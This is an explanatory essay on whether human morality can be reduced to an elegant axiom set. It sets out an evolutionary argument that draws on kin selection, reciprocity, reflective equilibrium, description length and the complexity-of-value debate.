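# Can human morality be reduced to a few axioms? The argument from evolution

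## The argument, and what it would mean to reduce morality to axioms

Moral philosophers have often tried to derive people's many judgements about right and wrong from a few general principles, much as Euclid derived the theorems of geometry from a few axioms. Those who think the project can succeed disagree about which principles to use. Others think it must fail, and one of their arguments starts from evolution. Natural selection favoured whatever dispositions got genes copied. That process did not require the dispositions to fit together, so we should not expect a short and consistent list of principles to capture them.

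The difficulty arises in ordinary cases. A woman's brother is ill and there is nothing to eat in the house. The neighbour, who is away for a week, has a full store of food and has made it clear that nobody may touch it. She ought to feed her brother and she ought not to steal, but she cannot do both. The case for taking the food looks stronger if the brother will die without it, and weaker if the neighbour's children depend on the store or, to many people, if the sick man is a stranger from two villages away. The philosopher W. D. Ross (1930) was considering a similar clash in *What Makes Right Acts Right?* when he wrote that people would not in general think it justifiable "to steal from one in order to give alms to another".

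### What an axiom set has to do

An axiom set in ethics is a short list of general moral principles that, together with the facts of a case, imply the verdict. Given the facts about the brother, the neighbour and the food, someone could apply the principles to work out whether the woman may take it. The British philosopher Bernard Williams denied that ethics could have any such thing, but in 1981 he described it in nearly the same terms, as a structure that combines with some empirical facts to give "a decision procedure for moral reasoning" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams*, 2006).

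Such a set has to be consistent, which means that its principles can all be true together and never give opposite verdicts on the same act, whatever the facts. The rules "always feed a starving relative if you can" and "never take food without the owner's consent" are each clear, but in the brother's case they imply both that the woman must take the food and that she must not. Anyone who wants to keep both rules has to rank them or add an exception to one.

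A set can also be consistent but of little use because it leaves most questions open. "Never torture anyone for amusement" is consistent but has no bearing on the neighbour's store. Coverage of cases is therefore a separate test, which a set can pass to varying degrees. Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, define a theory as a consistent set of principles whose content is everything that follows from them, and allow that this content may leave some questions on a topic unanswered.

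The verdicts must also fit people's judgements. Beisbart and colleagues count three ways a theory can fall short: it can contradict a person's judgements, fail to imply them, or have implications the person does not accept. Ross put great weight on fit. He regarded the moral convictions of thoughtful people as "the data of ethics", just as sense-perceptions are the data of a natural science. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross*, he held that a theory should not discard these convictions for the sake of a simpler system.

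A reduction of morality to axioms must be brief, since anyone can reproduce a person's judgements by listing them. Philosophers of science use "elegance" to refer to the number and conciseness of a theory's basic principles, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity* distinguishes this from parsimony, which concerns how many kinds of thing the theory assumes to exist. An elegant axiom set is short, consistent and free of ad hoc exceptions.

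Statisticians have a way of measuring brevity that also shows what is wrong with ad hoc exceptions. Jorma Rissanen introduced it in 1978 as the minimum description length principle. The idea, according to *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (2019), is that the best explanation of some data is the one that gives the shortest description of them. In its simplest form, which appears in Grünwald's *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle*, one looks for the hypothesis H that makes this sum as small as possible for the data D:

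L(H) + L(D|H)

L(H) is the length of the hypothesis in bits. L(D|H) is the length of the data given the hypothesis, which amounts to the length of a list of the hypothesis's errors. Suppose a person has answered yes or no to each of 1,000 cases. Writing out the answers takes 1,000 bits. A principle that takes 100 bits to state and gets 970 cases right leaves 30 errors. Identifying each error takes about 10 bits, so the principle and its corrections take about 400 bits in total. A more elaborate principle that gets every case right but takes 700 bits to state is a worse description, because it is longer than the first principle and its corrections combined.

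An ad hoc exception only moves an item from the list of errors into the principle, where it still adds length. So a successful reduction of morality can leave some judgements unmatched, provided it matches enough of them, briefly enough, to improve on both the bare list of judgements and rival reductions. There is no agreed threshold for how short a reduction must be to count as elegant.

### Utilitarianism and Kantian ethics

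Utilitarianism is the theory that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being, with everyone's well-being counting equally. Ross divided its classical form into two claims, that whatever produces the most good is right and that pleasure is the only thing good in itself. G. E. Moore and Hastings Rashdall kept the first but recognised other goods besides pleasure. On either version, the woman has to add up what her brother gains from eating, subtract what the neighbour loses, allow for the damage to trust between households, and compare the result with that of her other options. This single principle decides every case except ties. It gives no special weight to the fact that the sick man is her brother. Ross objected on this point. If keeping a promise and breaking it to help someone else would do equal good, he would not hesitate to keep it, but a utilitarian has no reason to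 prefer either.

In Kantian ethics, which comes from the eighteenth-century German philosopher Immanuel Kant, whether an act is right depends on the principle behind it, not on its results. Kant's best-known test is to ask whether one could will that everybody act on the same principle. A companion formula forbids treating a person merely as a means. "Take other people's food whenever your family needs it" seems to fail the test, since there would be little point in storing food if everybody acted on it, though the outcome depends heavily on how one words the principle. Kant ranked competing duties. According to Ross, he held that strict duties, such as keeping promises, paying debts and telling the truth, may never be broken to fulfil looser ones, such as relieving distress. If respect for property is a strict duty, the woman may not take the food, however ill her brother is.

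Ross thought both theories too simple to fit the facts. He instead listed seven kinds of prima facie duty: keeping promises, making up for past wrongs, gratitude, justice, doing good to others, improving oneself, and not injuring anyone. A prima facie duty is a feature of an act that would make it a duty if no other morally important feature counted against it. Ross thought a mature mind could see that these principles are true without proof, as it can with the axioms of geometry and arithmetic. But he denied that any principle leads from them to a verdict when two of them conflict. The agent has to study the situation and judge which duty is more pressing, and that judgment is never more than an opinion. So Ross had a few axioms, but not an axiom set in the sense defined above, because the verdict does not follow from them.

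### Describing moral judgement and saying what is right

"Reducing morality" can mean two different projects. A descriptive reduction finds principles that reproduce the moral judgements people make, while a normative reduction finds principles that specify what is right, whether or not people's judgements agree with them. The word "morality" is ambiguous in a similar way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Evolutionary Biology* explains that scientists who ask how morality evolved mean the observable fact that humans judge and feel in certain ways. Someone who asks whether morality requires large sacrifices for distant strangers wants to know how to live, which cannot be settled by surveying people's opinions.

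The descriptive project owes its modern form to the American philosopher John Rawls. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971) he compared the moral capacity to a speaker's sense of grammar, citing the linguist Noam Chomsky. An English speaker can tell at once that a new sentence is well formed, usually without being able to state a single rule. Linguists try to find principles that sort sentences as she does. Moral judgement looks similar, since people can judge an unlimited number of cases, most of them new. Rawls proposed describing this capacity by finding principles which, together with a person's beliefs about the circumstances, would lead to the judgements she in fact makes. *Is Morality an Elegant Machine or a Kludge?* (Stich, 2006) traces this project back to Plato's *Republic*, where Socrates tests Cephalus's account of justice against the case of a man who left his weapons with a friend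 and wants them back when he is out of his mind. The account fails because hardly anyone thinks that the friend should return them.

The comparison with grammar also gives a reason to prefer a short set of axioms. *Minimum Description Length and Compositionality* applies description length to language, treating the language as data and its grammar as a theory of that data. Other things being equal, the more compact grammar is better. In ethics, a person's judgements would be the data and the axioms would be the grammar. But the mind may not contain anything so well integrated. Stich himself leaned towards the view that it is a kludge, a working device put together from parts made for other purposes.

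The analogy with language has an important limit. A construction that all native speakers accept is English, but we can still ask whether an act that everybody condemns is wrong. A descriptive reduction could therefore succeed or fail without settling the normative question. If it fails, a utilitarian may grant that her principle misdescribes most people's judgements and reply that most people are mistaken.

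Rawls himself moves from judgements to principles that a person could justifiably hold by seeking reflective equilibrium, the state reached by revising principles and judgements about cases until they fit each other. This is the dominant method in moral and political philosophy, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*. A person starts from her considered judgements, which are those she makes when she is well informed and calm and has nothing to gain from the answer. She then looks for principles that would account for them, and where the two conflict she may revise either. Suppose the woman thinks that she may take the neighbour's food for her brother, but that the neighbour would do wrong to take hers for his. If the circumstances are the same, no principle that applies to both households alike can accommodate both judgements. She has to give one of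 them up, find a relevant difference, or persuade herself that the demand for equal treatment is weaker than it seemed.

In a narrow reflective equilibrium, she only makes her initial opinions consistent. Rawls favoured a wide one, in which she also considers rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and relevant findings from psychology, economics or biology. She may then revise even her firmest convictions. He allowed that different people, or one person at different times, might reach different conclusions, and he said that the method was "a kind of psychology" that did not presuppose objective moral truths. Others take its results as evidence of such truths.

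Beisbart and colleagues turned the method into a formal model that a computer can run. Each combination of theory and judgements gets a score:

Z = α<sub>A</sub> · account + α<sub>S</sub> · systematicity + α<sub>F</sub> · faithfulness

Account is the fit between theory and present judgements. Systematicity rises with the amount that the theory implies and falls with the number of its principles. Faithfulness is the closeness of the present judgements to the ones the person began with. The three coefficients are non-negative and add up to one. The program holds the judgements fixed and picks the theory with the best score, then holds that theory fixed and picks the best judgements, and repeats the two steps until neither changes anything. Beisbart and colleagues prove that the process always stops and that the score never falls. In one of their examples, the principle is that one must always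 save the largest number of lives possible. It scores well on systematicity if it has many implications, but it implies that one should shove a man off a bridge if his death would save five others. A person who began by judging this impermissible would lose some faithfulness by changing that judgement to fit the theory. The coefficients determine how much this loss lowers the total score.

### Natural selection and the "goals" of genes

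The evolutionary argument relies on gene-level selection, the view that natural selection favours genes according to how they affect the number of copies made of them. Organisms differ, partly because their genes differ, and some differences help an organism, or relatives who carry the same genes, to leave offspring. The genes behind those differences become more common. An individual's inclusive fitness is its whole effect on the spread of its genes, both through its own offspring and through its relatives, with the effect through relatives discounted by relatedness. A full sister counts at one half because she has an even chance of sharing any gene variant that a person carries.

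Writers on evolution often speak of what a gene "wants", or of its "goal" of getting copied. These are figures of speech, since a gene is a stretch of DNA and cannot foresee or prefer anything. They are shorthand for the claim that the variants now common are those whose effects happened to multiply them in earlier generations. "Selection built this disposition" is the same kind of shorthand.

People do not have the goal of spreading their genes either, as Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on rationality and artificial intelligence, argues in *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007). He observes that no one had an explicit concept of inclusive fitness before the twentieth century, so ancestral people could not have been aiming at it. They pursued proxies instead, things that creatures naturally pursue because doing so tended to raise fitness in ancestral conditions. For example, people eat apples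 because they taste good, without needing a theory about surviving the winter. People go on pursuing a proxy even when it no longer leads to reproduction, as when they have sex with contraception. Selection's single criterion has thus produced many separate motives, which Yudkowsky calls "a thousand shards of desire".

The same is true of kindness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's treatment of evolution and morality stresses that biological altruism, behaviour that raises another organism's reproductive fitness, has nothing essentially to do with motives. A sister who feeds her brother may care only about him, for his own sake. The evolutionary account of how people came to care in this way does not show that their caring is disguised calculation.

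### The argument

The LessWrong Wiki's *Complexity of value*, a page from an online community concerned with reasoning and artificial intelligence, states the argument most directly. It claims that human values have high Kolmogorov complexity, meaning that even the shortest computer program able to specify them would be long. According to the page, selection pressures produced separate psychological drives that now operate without reference to those pressures, so there is no reason to expect the things people value for their own sake to reduce to one thing or to each other. To illustrate, the page reproduces a list by the philosopher William Frankena that includes life, health, pleasure, knowledge, beauty, friendship, just distribution, freedom, adventure and a good reputation.

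For moral values in particular, one can set the argument out in five premises and a conclusion.

1. Natural selection built human moral dispositions for their effect on gene copying.
2. It built several such dispositions, for different kinds of relationship.
3. The verdicts of these dispositions clash in some cases.
4. No short, consistent set of principles reproduces the verdicts.
5. Reflection cannot remove the clashes without giving up values that people would keep.

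Conclusion: human morality resists reduction to an elegant axiom set.

A moral disposition, in premises 1 and 2, is a standing tendency to judge, feel or act in a moral way, such as favouring kin or resenting cheats. Both premises are claims about biological history. Favouring kin is usually explained by kin selection, which is selection for helping relatives, and resenting cheats by reciprocity, which is selection for returning help. Premise 3 is about psychology, and the woman at the neighbour's store is meant to illustrate it. Concern for her brother inclines her to take the food, but respect for the property of a neighbour she has to go on living with inclines her against it.

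Premise 4 is stronger than premise 3. Two dispositions might clash in thousands of cases, yet a short principle could still describe the whole pattern if the outcome depended on some simple feature, such as the size of the need. Premise 4 rules this out. The argument up to this point supports a conclusion about descriptive reduction, but a defender of normative reduction can still reply that people should revise the unreflective judgements that don't fit the axioms. Premise 5 addresses this reply with a claim about what would be left after reflective equilibrium. The idea is that a person could always make her values consistent, for instance by ceasing to care specially about her family, but that on reflection she would refuse to do so. The LessWrong Wiki's case against simple principles of ethics assumes that every human value is morally relevant, though the page concedes that someone could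 coherently hold that only some of them are, and that these form a manageable subset.

Someone persuaded by all five premises can still think that a person's morality has order in it. A fallback proposal is that each person holds several rule systems at once, each an internally consistent set of moral rules that gives verdicts over a range of cases. The woman might have one system about what family members owe each other, another about property and agreements, and perhaps one about suffering wherever it occurs. Each system has a weight, a number for how much it counts in her overall judgement, and an aggregation rule combines the weighted verdicts into one. Two sisters could then share every rule and still disagree about the neighbour's food because one of them gives more weight to kinship. The rules, weights and aggregation rule together fix a verdict in each case, so this account of morality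 is still orderly, though not elegant. But each part lengthens the description, which is worth having only if it is shorter than a plain list of what the person thinks.

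## How selection on genes produces several moral dispositions

According to premises 1 and 2, natural selection built several moral dispositions in people for their effect on gene copying. This single criterion can produce several dispositions because helping others can increase the number of copies of a gene in different ways. Biologists have found three, each of which depends on a different fact about the people involved.

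### Kin selection

Until the 1960s, mathematical models of natural selection allowed for parental care but for hardly any other behaviour that did an animal more harm than good. Hamilton (1964), in *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour. I*, pointed out that parental care is only the most familiar example of how selection can favour helping relatives. A gene that causes a mother to feed her young can spread because each of them has a 50% chance of carrying it. Full siblings have the same chance of sharing the gene, so a gene that causes an animal to feed its siblings could spread too.

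Suppose that a carrier of such a gene does something that costs her C offspring and gives a relative B extra offspring. Relatedness, written r, is the fraction of a relative's genes that one can expect to be copies of one's own, inherited from a shared ancestor. It is 1/2 for a full sibling, 1/4 for a half-sibling, 1/8 for a first cousin and close to zero for a stranger. Hamilton divided the benefit into two parts. A part of size rB goes to copies of the carrier's own genes. The rest, (1 − r)B, goes to other genes in the proportions in which the population already has them, so it can slow a change in gene frequencies but cannot reverse it. The carrier's own loss counts in full. The gene therefore spreads when

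rB > C

Under Hamilton's rule, selection favours helping a relative when rB is greater than C, where r is their relatedness, B is the relative's gain in reproductive success and C is the helper's loss. If a woman loses 1 unit by giving food to her brother and he gains 3, rB is 1.5 and selection favours the gift. For a half-brother rB is 0.75 and for a cousin 0.375, so selection opposes the same gift to either of them. Hamilton illustrated the rule with a model population in which nobody would die for one other person, but anyone would die to save more than two brothers, four half-brothers or eight first cousins.

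The rule applies to taking as well as giving. Selection favours taking from a full sibling if the taker gains more than half of what the sibling loses. For a half-sibling the threshold is a quarter, and for a stranger any gain is enough. Kin selection could therefore explain why the woman wants to feed her brother, but not why she is reluctant to rob an unrelated neighbour. If people hesitate to steal from non-relatives and resent those who do, there must be another explanation.

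Hamilton's simplified model assumes that organisms reproduce once, mate at random and have genes that fully determine their behaviour. His figures for relatedness are good approximations only when selection is slow. Frank (2013), in a history of the theory, describes how it improved through the study of natural patterns such as dispersal and sex ratios. That is a good record for a biological theory, but these patterns are very different from a sense of duty. Hamilton's rule specifies what selection favours, and showing that people's moral feelings follow it requires separate evidence about people.

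### Reciprocity

Robert Trivers, an American biologist, proposed in 1971 that selection could also favour helping non-relatives who return the help. The usual model is a repeated prisoner's dilemma. For example, two neighbours might each have food to spare from time to time. In every round, each can keep everything or share, which takes 1 from her and gives the other 3. The payoff is therefore 3 for exploiting a partner who cooperates (T), 2 for mutual cooperation (R), 0 for mutual refusal (P) and −1 for cooperating with someone who refuses (S). These payoffs satisfy the two conditions that define the game, which Dean (2012), in *Evolution and Moral Diversity*, writes as T > R > P > S and 2R > T + S. The second condition means that steady sharing beats taking turns to exploit each other.

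In a single round, keeping everything pays better whatever the neighbour does. Now suppose that after each round there is a chance w of another one. If w is 0.9, the two can expect ten rounds in all. A neighbour who plays "tit for tat" shares in the first round and afterwards copies what the other did last time. Two such neighbours earn 2 a round, or 20 in total. Someone who never shares takes 3 from a tit-for-tat player in the first round and nothing after that. For any cost and benefit, reciprocators do better against each other than a permanent cheat does against them when (B − C)/(1 − w) > B, which simplifies to

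wB > C

This has the same form as Hamilton's rule, with the chance of meeting again in place of relatedness.

Reciprocity is hard to get started, however. A lone reciprocator among cheats loses 1 to each of them and never earns it back. In this example, she does better than they do only if more than one in 18 of the people she deals with are also reciprocators. The first partners may have been relatives. *The Biology of Moral Systems* (Alexander 1987) suggests that reciprocity grew either out of help within families, once benefits began to pass both ways, or out of exchanges between mates. Trivers connected reciprocity with friendship, gratitude, sympathy, guilt and anger at cheats. Once reciprocity existed, selection could favor these emotions because they would help a person keep good partners and drop bad ones.

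Alexander, a biologist, added a third process, indirect reciprocity, which arises when other people watch an exchange. Suppose Ann helps Ben, and Ben repays her. A third villager who saw this then helps Ben, expecting him to repay her too. She would have avoided him if he had given Ann nothing back. Similarly, a villager who sees Ann hurt Ben may punish Ann for fear of being next. According to Alexander, a generous person may gain because onlookers choose her as a partner, because the group honours or pays her, or because the group's success benefits her descendants and other relatives. Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund later modelled indirect reciprocity and derived the corresponding condition, qB > C, where q is the chance of knowing another person's reputation.

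People are selective when they help relatives and exchange partners. But Alexander thought indirect reciprocity had made people willing to make small sacrifices for almost anyone in need, because onlookers take a person's conduct in one relationship as a sign of how she will behave in others. Indirect reciprocity also rewards deception, since people can gain a reputation for generosity without being generous. He expected cheats and those who detect them to keep getting better in response to each other indefinitely.

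These models support premise 2. One criterion can favour devotion to kin, loyalty to partners and concern for one's good name, and each disposition responds to something different. A gift that takes 1 from the giver and is worth 3 to the recipient meets the criterion for a brother because r is 1/2, and for a neighbour because w is 0.9. It may not meet it for a stranger the giver will never see again, if nobody is watching. The models do not rule out contributions from other processes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also lists group selection, in which groups with more altruists outdo groups with fewer. The models also do not show that selection produced three separate mechanisms in the brain rather than a single flexible one that responds to three kinds of information.

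### Opposed interests within a family and within a genome

Gene-level selection can also set close relatives against one another, as Trivers showed for parents and children in 1974. Suppose a child can gain B while a full sibling loses C, for example by taking more than its share of the food. The mother is equally related to both, so for her the gain counts as B/2 and the loss as C/2, and selection on her behaviour favours the transfer only if B exceeds C. For the child, its own gain counts in full and its sibling's loss counts half, so selection on its behaviour favours the transfer whenever B exceeds C/2. If C is 10 and B is 7, the net effect is 3.5 − 5 = −1.5 for the mother and 7 − 5 = +2 for the child. When C is 10, their interests conflict for any B between 5 and 10.

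The same difference appears when a child can give something to its sibling. Selection favours a mother who encourages the gift if the sibling gains more than the child loses, but it favours a child who gives only if the sibling gains more than twice what the child loses. Trivers therefore expected parents to urge their children to be more generous than the children would be unprompted. In *Robert Trivers*, Vance and Shackelford (2021) also predict that a child may try to get a disproportionate share of its parents' investment, to the detriment of its siblings.

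The arithmetic is more secure than its application to behaviour. In *Evolutionary theory of parent-offspring conflict*, Godfray (1995) wrote that it was unclear how the genetic conflict appears in the behaviour of parents and young, and that many biologists were dissatisfied because the theory had produced so few testable predictions. He was more hopeful about models that predict how a conflict is resolved than about those that only define its possible extent. Quarrels between siblings are consistent with the theory, but also with the much simpler explanation that hungry children want food.

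Upbringing may turn a conflict between mother and child into a conflict within the child's own values. If a girl's mother teaches her to share equally with her sister, and the girl comes to believe that she should, she holds a norm closer to her mother's optimum but has an inclination closer to her own. Alexander thought something similar happens throughout society. Each person gains if her neighbours are a little more moral than she is, so each has a motive to praise ideals of selflessness that few people live up to. If he is right, people grow up among moral rules that others had an interest in getting them to accept.

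The evolutionary biologist David Haig has found the same opposition inside a single genome. Most genes work the same way whichever parent they came from, but some imprinted genes are active only if they came from the father, and others only if they came from the mother. Suppose a child can gain 3 by making a half-sibling lose 10, and the two share a mother but not a father. A gene that the child got from its mother has an even chance of being in the half-sibling too, so the balance for that gene is 3 − 5, or −2. A gene from the father has no chance of being there, so its balance is +3. Selection can therefore favour genes that make the child take more from the mother when they come from the father and less when they come from her. In mice, a gene for a growth factor is active in the fetus mainly when it comes from the father, while a gene for a receptor that removes the growth factor is active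 when it comes from the mother. The evidence is best for growth in the womb, and the idea that imprinting also produces conflicting moral feelings in adults is conjecture.

All these conflicts come from differences in relatedness and disappear when r is 1 for everyone. Between members of a clone, Hamilton's rule reduces to B > C, so selection favours helping whenever the total gain is positive. This is close to utilitarianism, with offspring in place of well-being. Alexander held that evolutionary theory predicts utilitarian behaviour only where the interests of the individual and the group coincide, as they do in a clone and may do for a time in a group that will perish unless everyone defends it. Such coincidence is seldom found in human groups. He thought philosophers who require consistency had trouble with human nature because a being with both egoistic and altruistic tendencies "has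 inconsistency built into it".

### Proxies and new environments

Even so, a creature could have many kinds of relationship without having clashing values. Under selection, every effect of an act counts only by how much it helps or hinders the spread of the creature's genes. If the neighbour's food is worth 3 to the woman's brother, that counts as 1.5 for her. If stealing it would lose her 2 through missed exchanges and a damaged reputation, the balance is −0.5 and she should leave the food alone. If her brother is dying and the food is worth 10 to him, the balance is +3 and she should take it. A creature that wanted only to spread its genes could do this sum and feel no conflict afterwards. Premise 3 therefore depends on the fact that people want a number of other things rather than to spread their genes.

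In *Thou Art Godshatter*, the essay that describes these proxies, Yudkowsky asks why selection did not install the desire for fitness itself. He grants that a pure fitness-seeker is possible in principle. It would eat without hunger, because it knew that starving creatures have no descendants. But its ancestors would have needed to know a great deal that biologists have only recently worked out, including the advantages of reciprocity. Brains also had feelings of reward for millions of years before any brain could plan months ahead. Selection added the ability to plan to an animal that already wanted food, sex, allies and the welfare of its siblings, rather than rebuilding the animal around a single aim. People have used that ability to get those things ever since.

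This explains why there are several proxies, but not how many. The phrase "thousand shards of desire" is rhetorical, and the essay's list of things that organisms evolved to find rewarding gives eight examples and is open-ended. The essay also leaves open how much the proxies overlap, which affects how briefly one could describe them.

Proxies go wrong when circumstances change. Nobody can see a gene, so helping relatives depends on proxies for kinship. Hamilton noted that where organisms stay close to their birthplace, their neighbours tend to be relatives, so even indiscriminate help to neighbours can spread. Humans seem to use a similar cue. In 2003 Debra Lieberman, John Tooby and Leda Cosmides tested an old hypothesis that children who grow up together come to treat each other as siblings. They found that the longer people had lived with a sibling of the opposite sex in childhood, the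 more strongly they condemned incest by others. In Israeli kibbutzim, where unrelated children were brought up together in communal nurseries, children from the same group very rarely married each other. Growing up together was a reliable sign of being siblings for most of human history, and it had the same effect on children who were not siblings.

*Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology*, an online essay that proposes to define human values by their evolutionary origin, says that human adaptations suit the life of Stone Age hunter-gatherers in Africa better than farming, and farming better than industrial society. Researchers call this mismatch. The essay's example is the love of sugar and fat, but mismatch can also cause moral proxies to diverge. In a small band, the person sleeping at the next fire was usually a relative or an in-law, an exchange partner, a member of one's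 own group and a witness to one's conduct, so people had several dispositions to help her. In a city these roles belong to different people. A cousin may live abroad, the neighbour may be a stranger, and the donor will never meet the child whom a donation would save. Dispositions that used to lead to the same act can now conflict. Such conflicts existed before cities, as the woman at the store shows, but are probably more common now.

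An evolved disposition may also give no verdict in unfamiliar cases. The same essay describes human moral intuitions as a rough partial ordering, which ranks some outcomes above others and leaves many pairs unranked. People firmly oppose killing everyone, for instance, but their intuitions have little bearing on questions far removed from ancestral life. This makes evolved morality look more incomplete than inconsistent, which helps those who want axioms, since a short principle may fill a gap without contradicting anything. A critic in the discussion below the essay thinks this description is too mild and says there is more evidence for the incoherence of human values "than there is for just about anything".

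### Differences between people

Dean argues that selection also maintains differences between individuals' moral dispositions, which the argument so far has ignored. The repeated prisoner's dilemma shows how this could happen. In a population where everyone else plays tit for tat, people who always share do as well as the rest, 20 each in the example above, because nobody cheats them. Their numbers can therefore grow by chance. When there are enough of them, a cheat can prosper, since she gets 3 in every round against one of them, or 30 in all. As cheats multiply and unconditional sharers die out, cautious players do better again. Dean cites a proof by Robert Boyd and Jeffrey Lorberbaum that no pure strategy in this game is safe from invasion by others, and simulations in which populations settle into shifting mixtures of strategies. In one simulation, a core of highly cooperative players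 survived inside a protective ring of suspicious ones.

Dean argues that keeping track of a changing social world takes time and energy, and that other people send false signals. Selection may therefore have produced limited flexibility and a range of inborn leanings, rather than a mind flexible enough to play every strategy as the occasion required. Extraverts, for example, may have more mates but run more physical risks, so that extraversion is most advantageous when it is rare.

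Dean's evidence that such leanings affect moral opinion comes mostly from research on politics in the United States. People who score high on openness, a trait that includes curiosity and a taste for novelty, tend to hold liberal views, and people who score high on conscientiousness tend to hold conservative ones. Both personality and political attitudes are partly heritable, though there seems to be no gene for either outlook. Dean says that researchers still have to test the link with moral judgement itself. Heritable differences can also persist without selection maintaining them, because new mutations constantly add variation too. The evolutionary part of his account therefore remains a plausible hypothesis.

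If he is right, no single set of axioms will reproduce everyone's moral judgements, however well it fits some people's. Each person's morality could still be simple, since two people could each live by a single simple principle and differ only in which one. His account fits the fallback proposal rather well, because inborn differences in fearfulness or trust could lead people to give different weights to the same rules.

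### Does an evolved morality have to be complicated?

The biology so far makes it likely that people have several moral dispositions, but what they value might still have a short description. The complexity-of-value thesis, which the LessWrong Wiki bases on this same evolutionary history, says that it does not. Its defenders argue from probability. The brain stores an enormous amount of information, and very few of the value systems it could contain have a short summary. They argue that expecting a simple one is like expecting the air in a room to gather in one corner, so anyone who proposes a simple summary needs strong evidence for it.

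Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written on these questions, objected that most of the information in a brain may have nothing to do with its owner's values. Some people with Tourette's syndrome curse involuntarily, and some people get addicted to gambling more easily than others. A full account of their brains would include these facts, but they need not regard them as part of their values. Dai thought the same might be true of much else. He felt boredom, but saw no clear reason to turn the feeling into a preference about how the future should go. When he thought for long enough about sympathy for other people, he found it unclear why he should keep that either. In his view, a person has to construct her preferences out of her intuitions, rather than start with a full set of values and discard some. She needs a reason for each preference she includes, so she might end up with only a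 few.

The comparison with the air in a room does not answer this, because it assumes that a person's values are a summary of everything in her head, while Dai was asking about the result of a selective process. A physicist's brain is as complicated as anybody else's, yet she may believe in a handful of short equations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy allows for something similar in ethics. Even if the capacity for moral judgement is an adaptation, people might reach particular moral conclusions by reasoning, free of any specific evolutionary influence, as they seem to do in physics. The capacity might instead be a by-product of general intelligence. But the encyclopedia treats it as equally open whether evolved emotions have shaped what people judge to be right from the beginning.

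Defenders of complexity reply that hardly anyone, when asked, would agree to give up sympathy. This is probably true, but it is a claim about what people endorse, so it needs evidence about people. It also doesn't apply equally to everyone. Someone who begins by guarding her values against simplification will probably end up with many of them, while someone who begins by looking for a justification for each may end up with few. Dai's objection doesn't dispute premises 1 and 2, but it means that premise 5 needs a defense, since that premise claims that reflection cannot remove the clashes without giving up values that people would keep.

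A different objection is that abundance, not evolution, made human values complicated. On this view, early humans had simple values. They wanted food, mates and success against their rivals, and their morality amounted to protecting relatives and friends and not hurting people they had to live with. Abundance then met most of these needs, and people kept trying to improve things without a clear target. People with enough to eat, for example, began to care about cuisine. Likewise, whether an animal's life has a very small value or none would have mattered little to a starving band, but it matters enormously to a society with enough resources to choose.

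This is partly true. Where survival no longer forces a choice, chance and fashion can decide a good deal, and one basic desire, such as the desire for status, can take many forms. But the early morality looks simple only because the summary of it is vague. "Protect your relatives and friends" does not specify whom the woman should feed when her brother and her friend are both hungry and she has food for only one. Scarcity makes such choices more urgent and more frequent. A full description of ancestral values would have to include how people made these choices, and the answers may have been as complicated then as they are today.

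The size of the human genome seems to set a firmer limit. Whatever people inherit genetically has to fit into their DNA, so innate values cannot be more complicated than the genome that helps to produce them. In the discussion under *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology*, its author remarks that one description of human values "fits in a ~4GB genome". That figure is too high. The human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs, and each takes 2 bits to record because it is one of four possibilities, so the total is about 775 megabytes. A plain text file would take up 3.1 gigabytes, but it would use a whole byte for each letter, which is four times what is needed. People carry two copies of the genome, but the copies are so similar that recording the second adds little.

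The true limit on innate values is lower still, because selection preserves only part of the genome. Most estimates put that part at 5 to 15 percent, or roughly 40 to 115 megabytes for the whole body. So the genome cannot list a verdict for every case a person might meet. At most it can help to build a brain that produces verdicts, and to that extent innate morality must be compact.

Being compact in this sense is still far from being elegant. A megabyte holds about as much text as a long novel. If only one part in a hundred of the lower figure concerned moral dispositions, it would take up 400 kilobytes, or 4,000 times as much as a principle that takes 100 bytes to write down. The limit is only a maximum, since a genome of any size could produce creatures with a single simple aim. It also applies only to what people inherit through their genes. The genome specifies a morality only together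 with a womb, a childhood and a society, and people learn many of their moral rules from others, which adds information that a count of base pairs leaves out.

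## Whether moral psychology is one system or a patchwork

Premise 2 is that selection built several moral dispositions. It also needs evidence about how people make moral judgements, because models of selection cannot show whether the mind has a separate mechanism for each kind of relationship. Psychologists disagree widely about this.

In the essay that discusses the comparison with grammar, Stich describes two extremes. On the elegant machine view, moral judgement rests on a set of rules that work smoothly together, important features of these rules are innate, and the innate features have an adaptive explanation. On the opposite view, the kludge view, moral judgements come from a jumble of mechanisms that often compete, people get much of the content of morality from the surrounding culture, and many of the most important facts about morality are evolutionary accidents.

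In the evolutionary argument against axioms, premise 1 matches the machine view that moral dispositions are adaptations, while premises 2 and 3 match the kludge view that these dispositions do not work smoothly together. Evidence for the kludge view can therefore weaken the argument as well as support it. It would weaken the argument if it showed that the clashing parts of morality are accidents of culture. People's values would still conflict, but natural selection would not be the direct reason.

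### A grammar of moral judgement

The legal scholar John Mikhail has developed the machine view furthest. In *Universal Moral Grammar* (2007), he argues that people judge acts as intuitive lawyers, following rules they cannot state. Like Rawls, he cites the range of new cases that people can judge, but he also points to distinctions that children draw although nobody seems to have taught them. For example, three- and four-year-olds judge two acts with the same result differently if only one was done on purpose.

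To explain why societies disagree about morality, Stich reports, supporters of the machine view borrow an idea from Chomsky, who suggested that some innate rules of language come with a choice of settings. Some languages put words like "in" before the noun and others put them after it, and a child learns which by listening. Similarly, an innate moral rule might require people to share food with their group, and the child would learn whether the group is the household or the village.

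Two of Mikhail's rules come from the law and from Catholic moral theology. The prohibition of intentional battery forbids deliberately touching someone in a harmful or offensive way without consent. The principle of double effect permits an otherwise forbidden act if four conditions hold. The agent must not intend the forbidden part as an end or a means, she must intend the good effects, the good effects must outweigh the bad ones, and there must be no better option.

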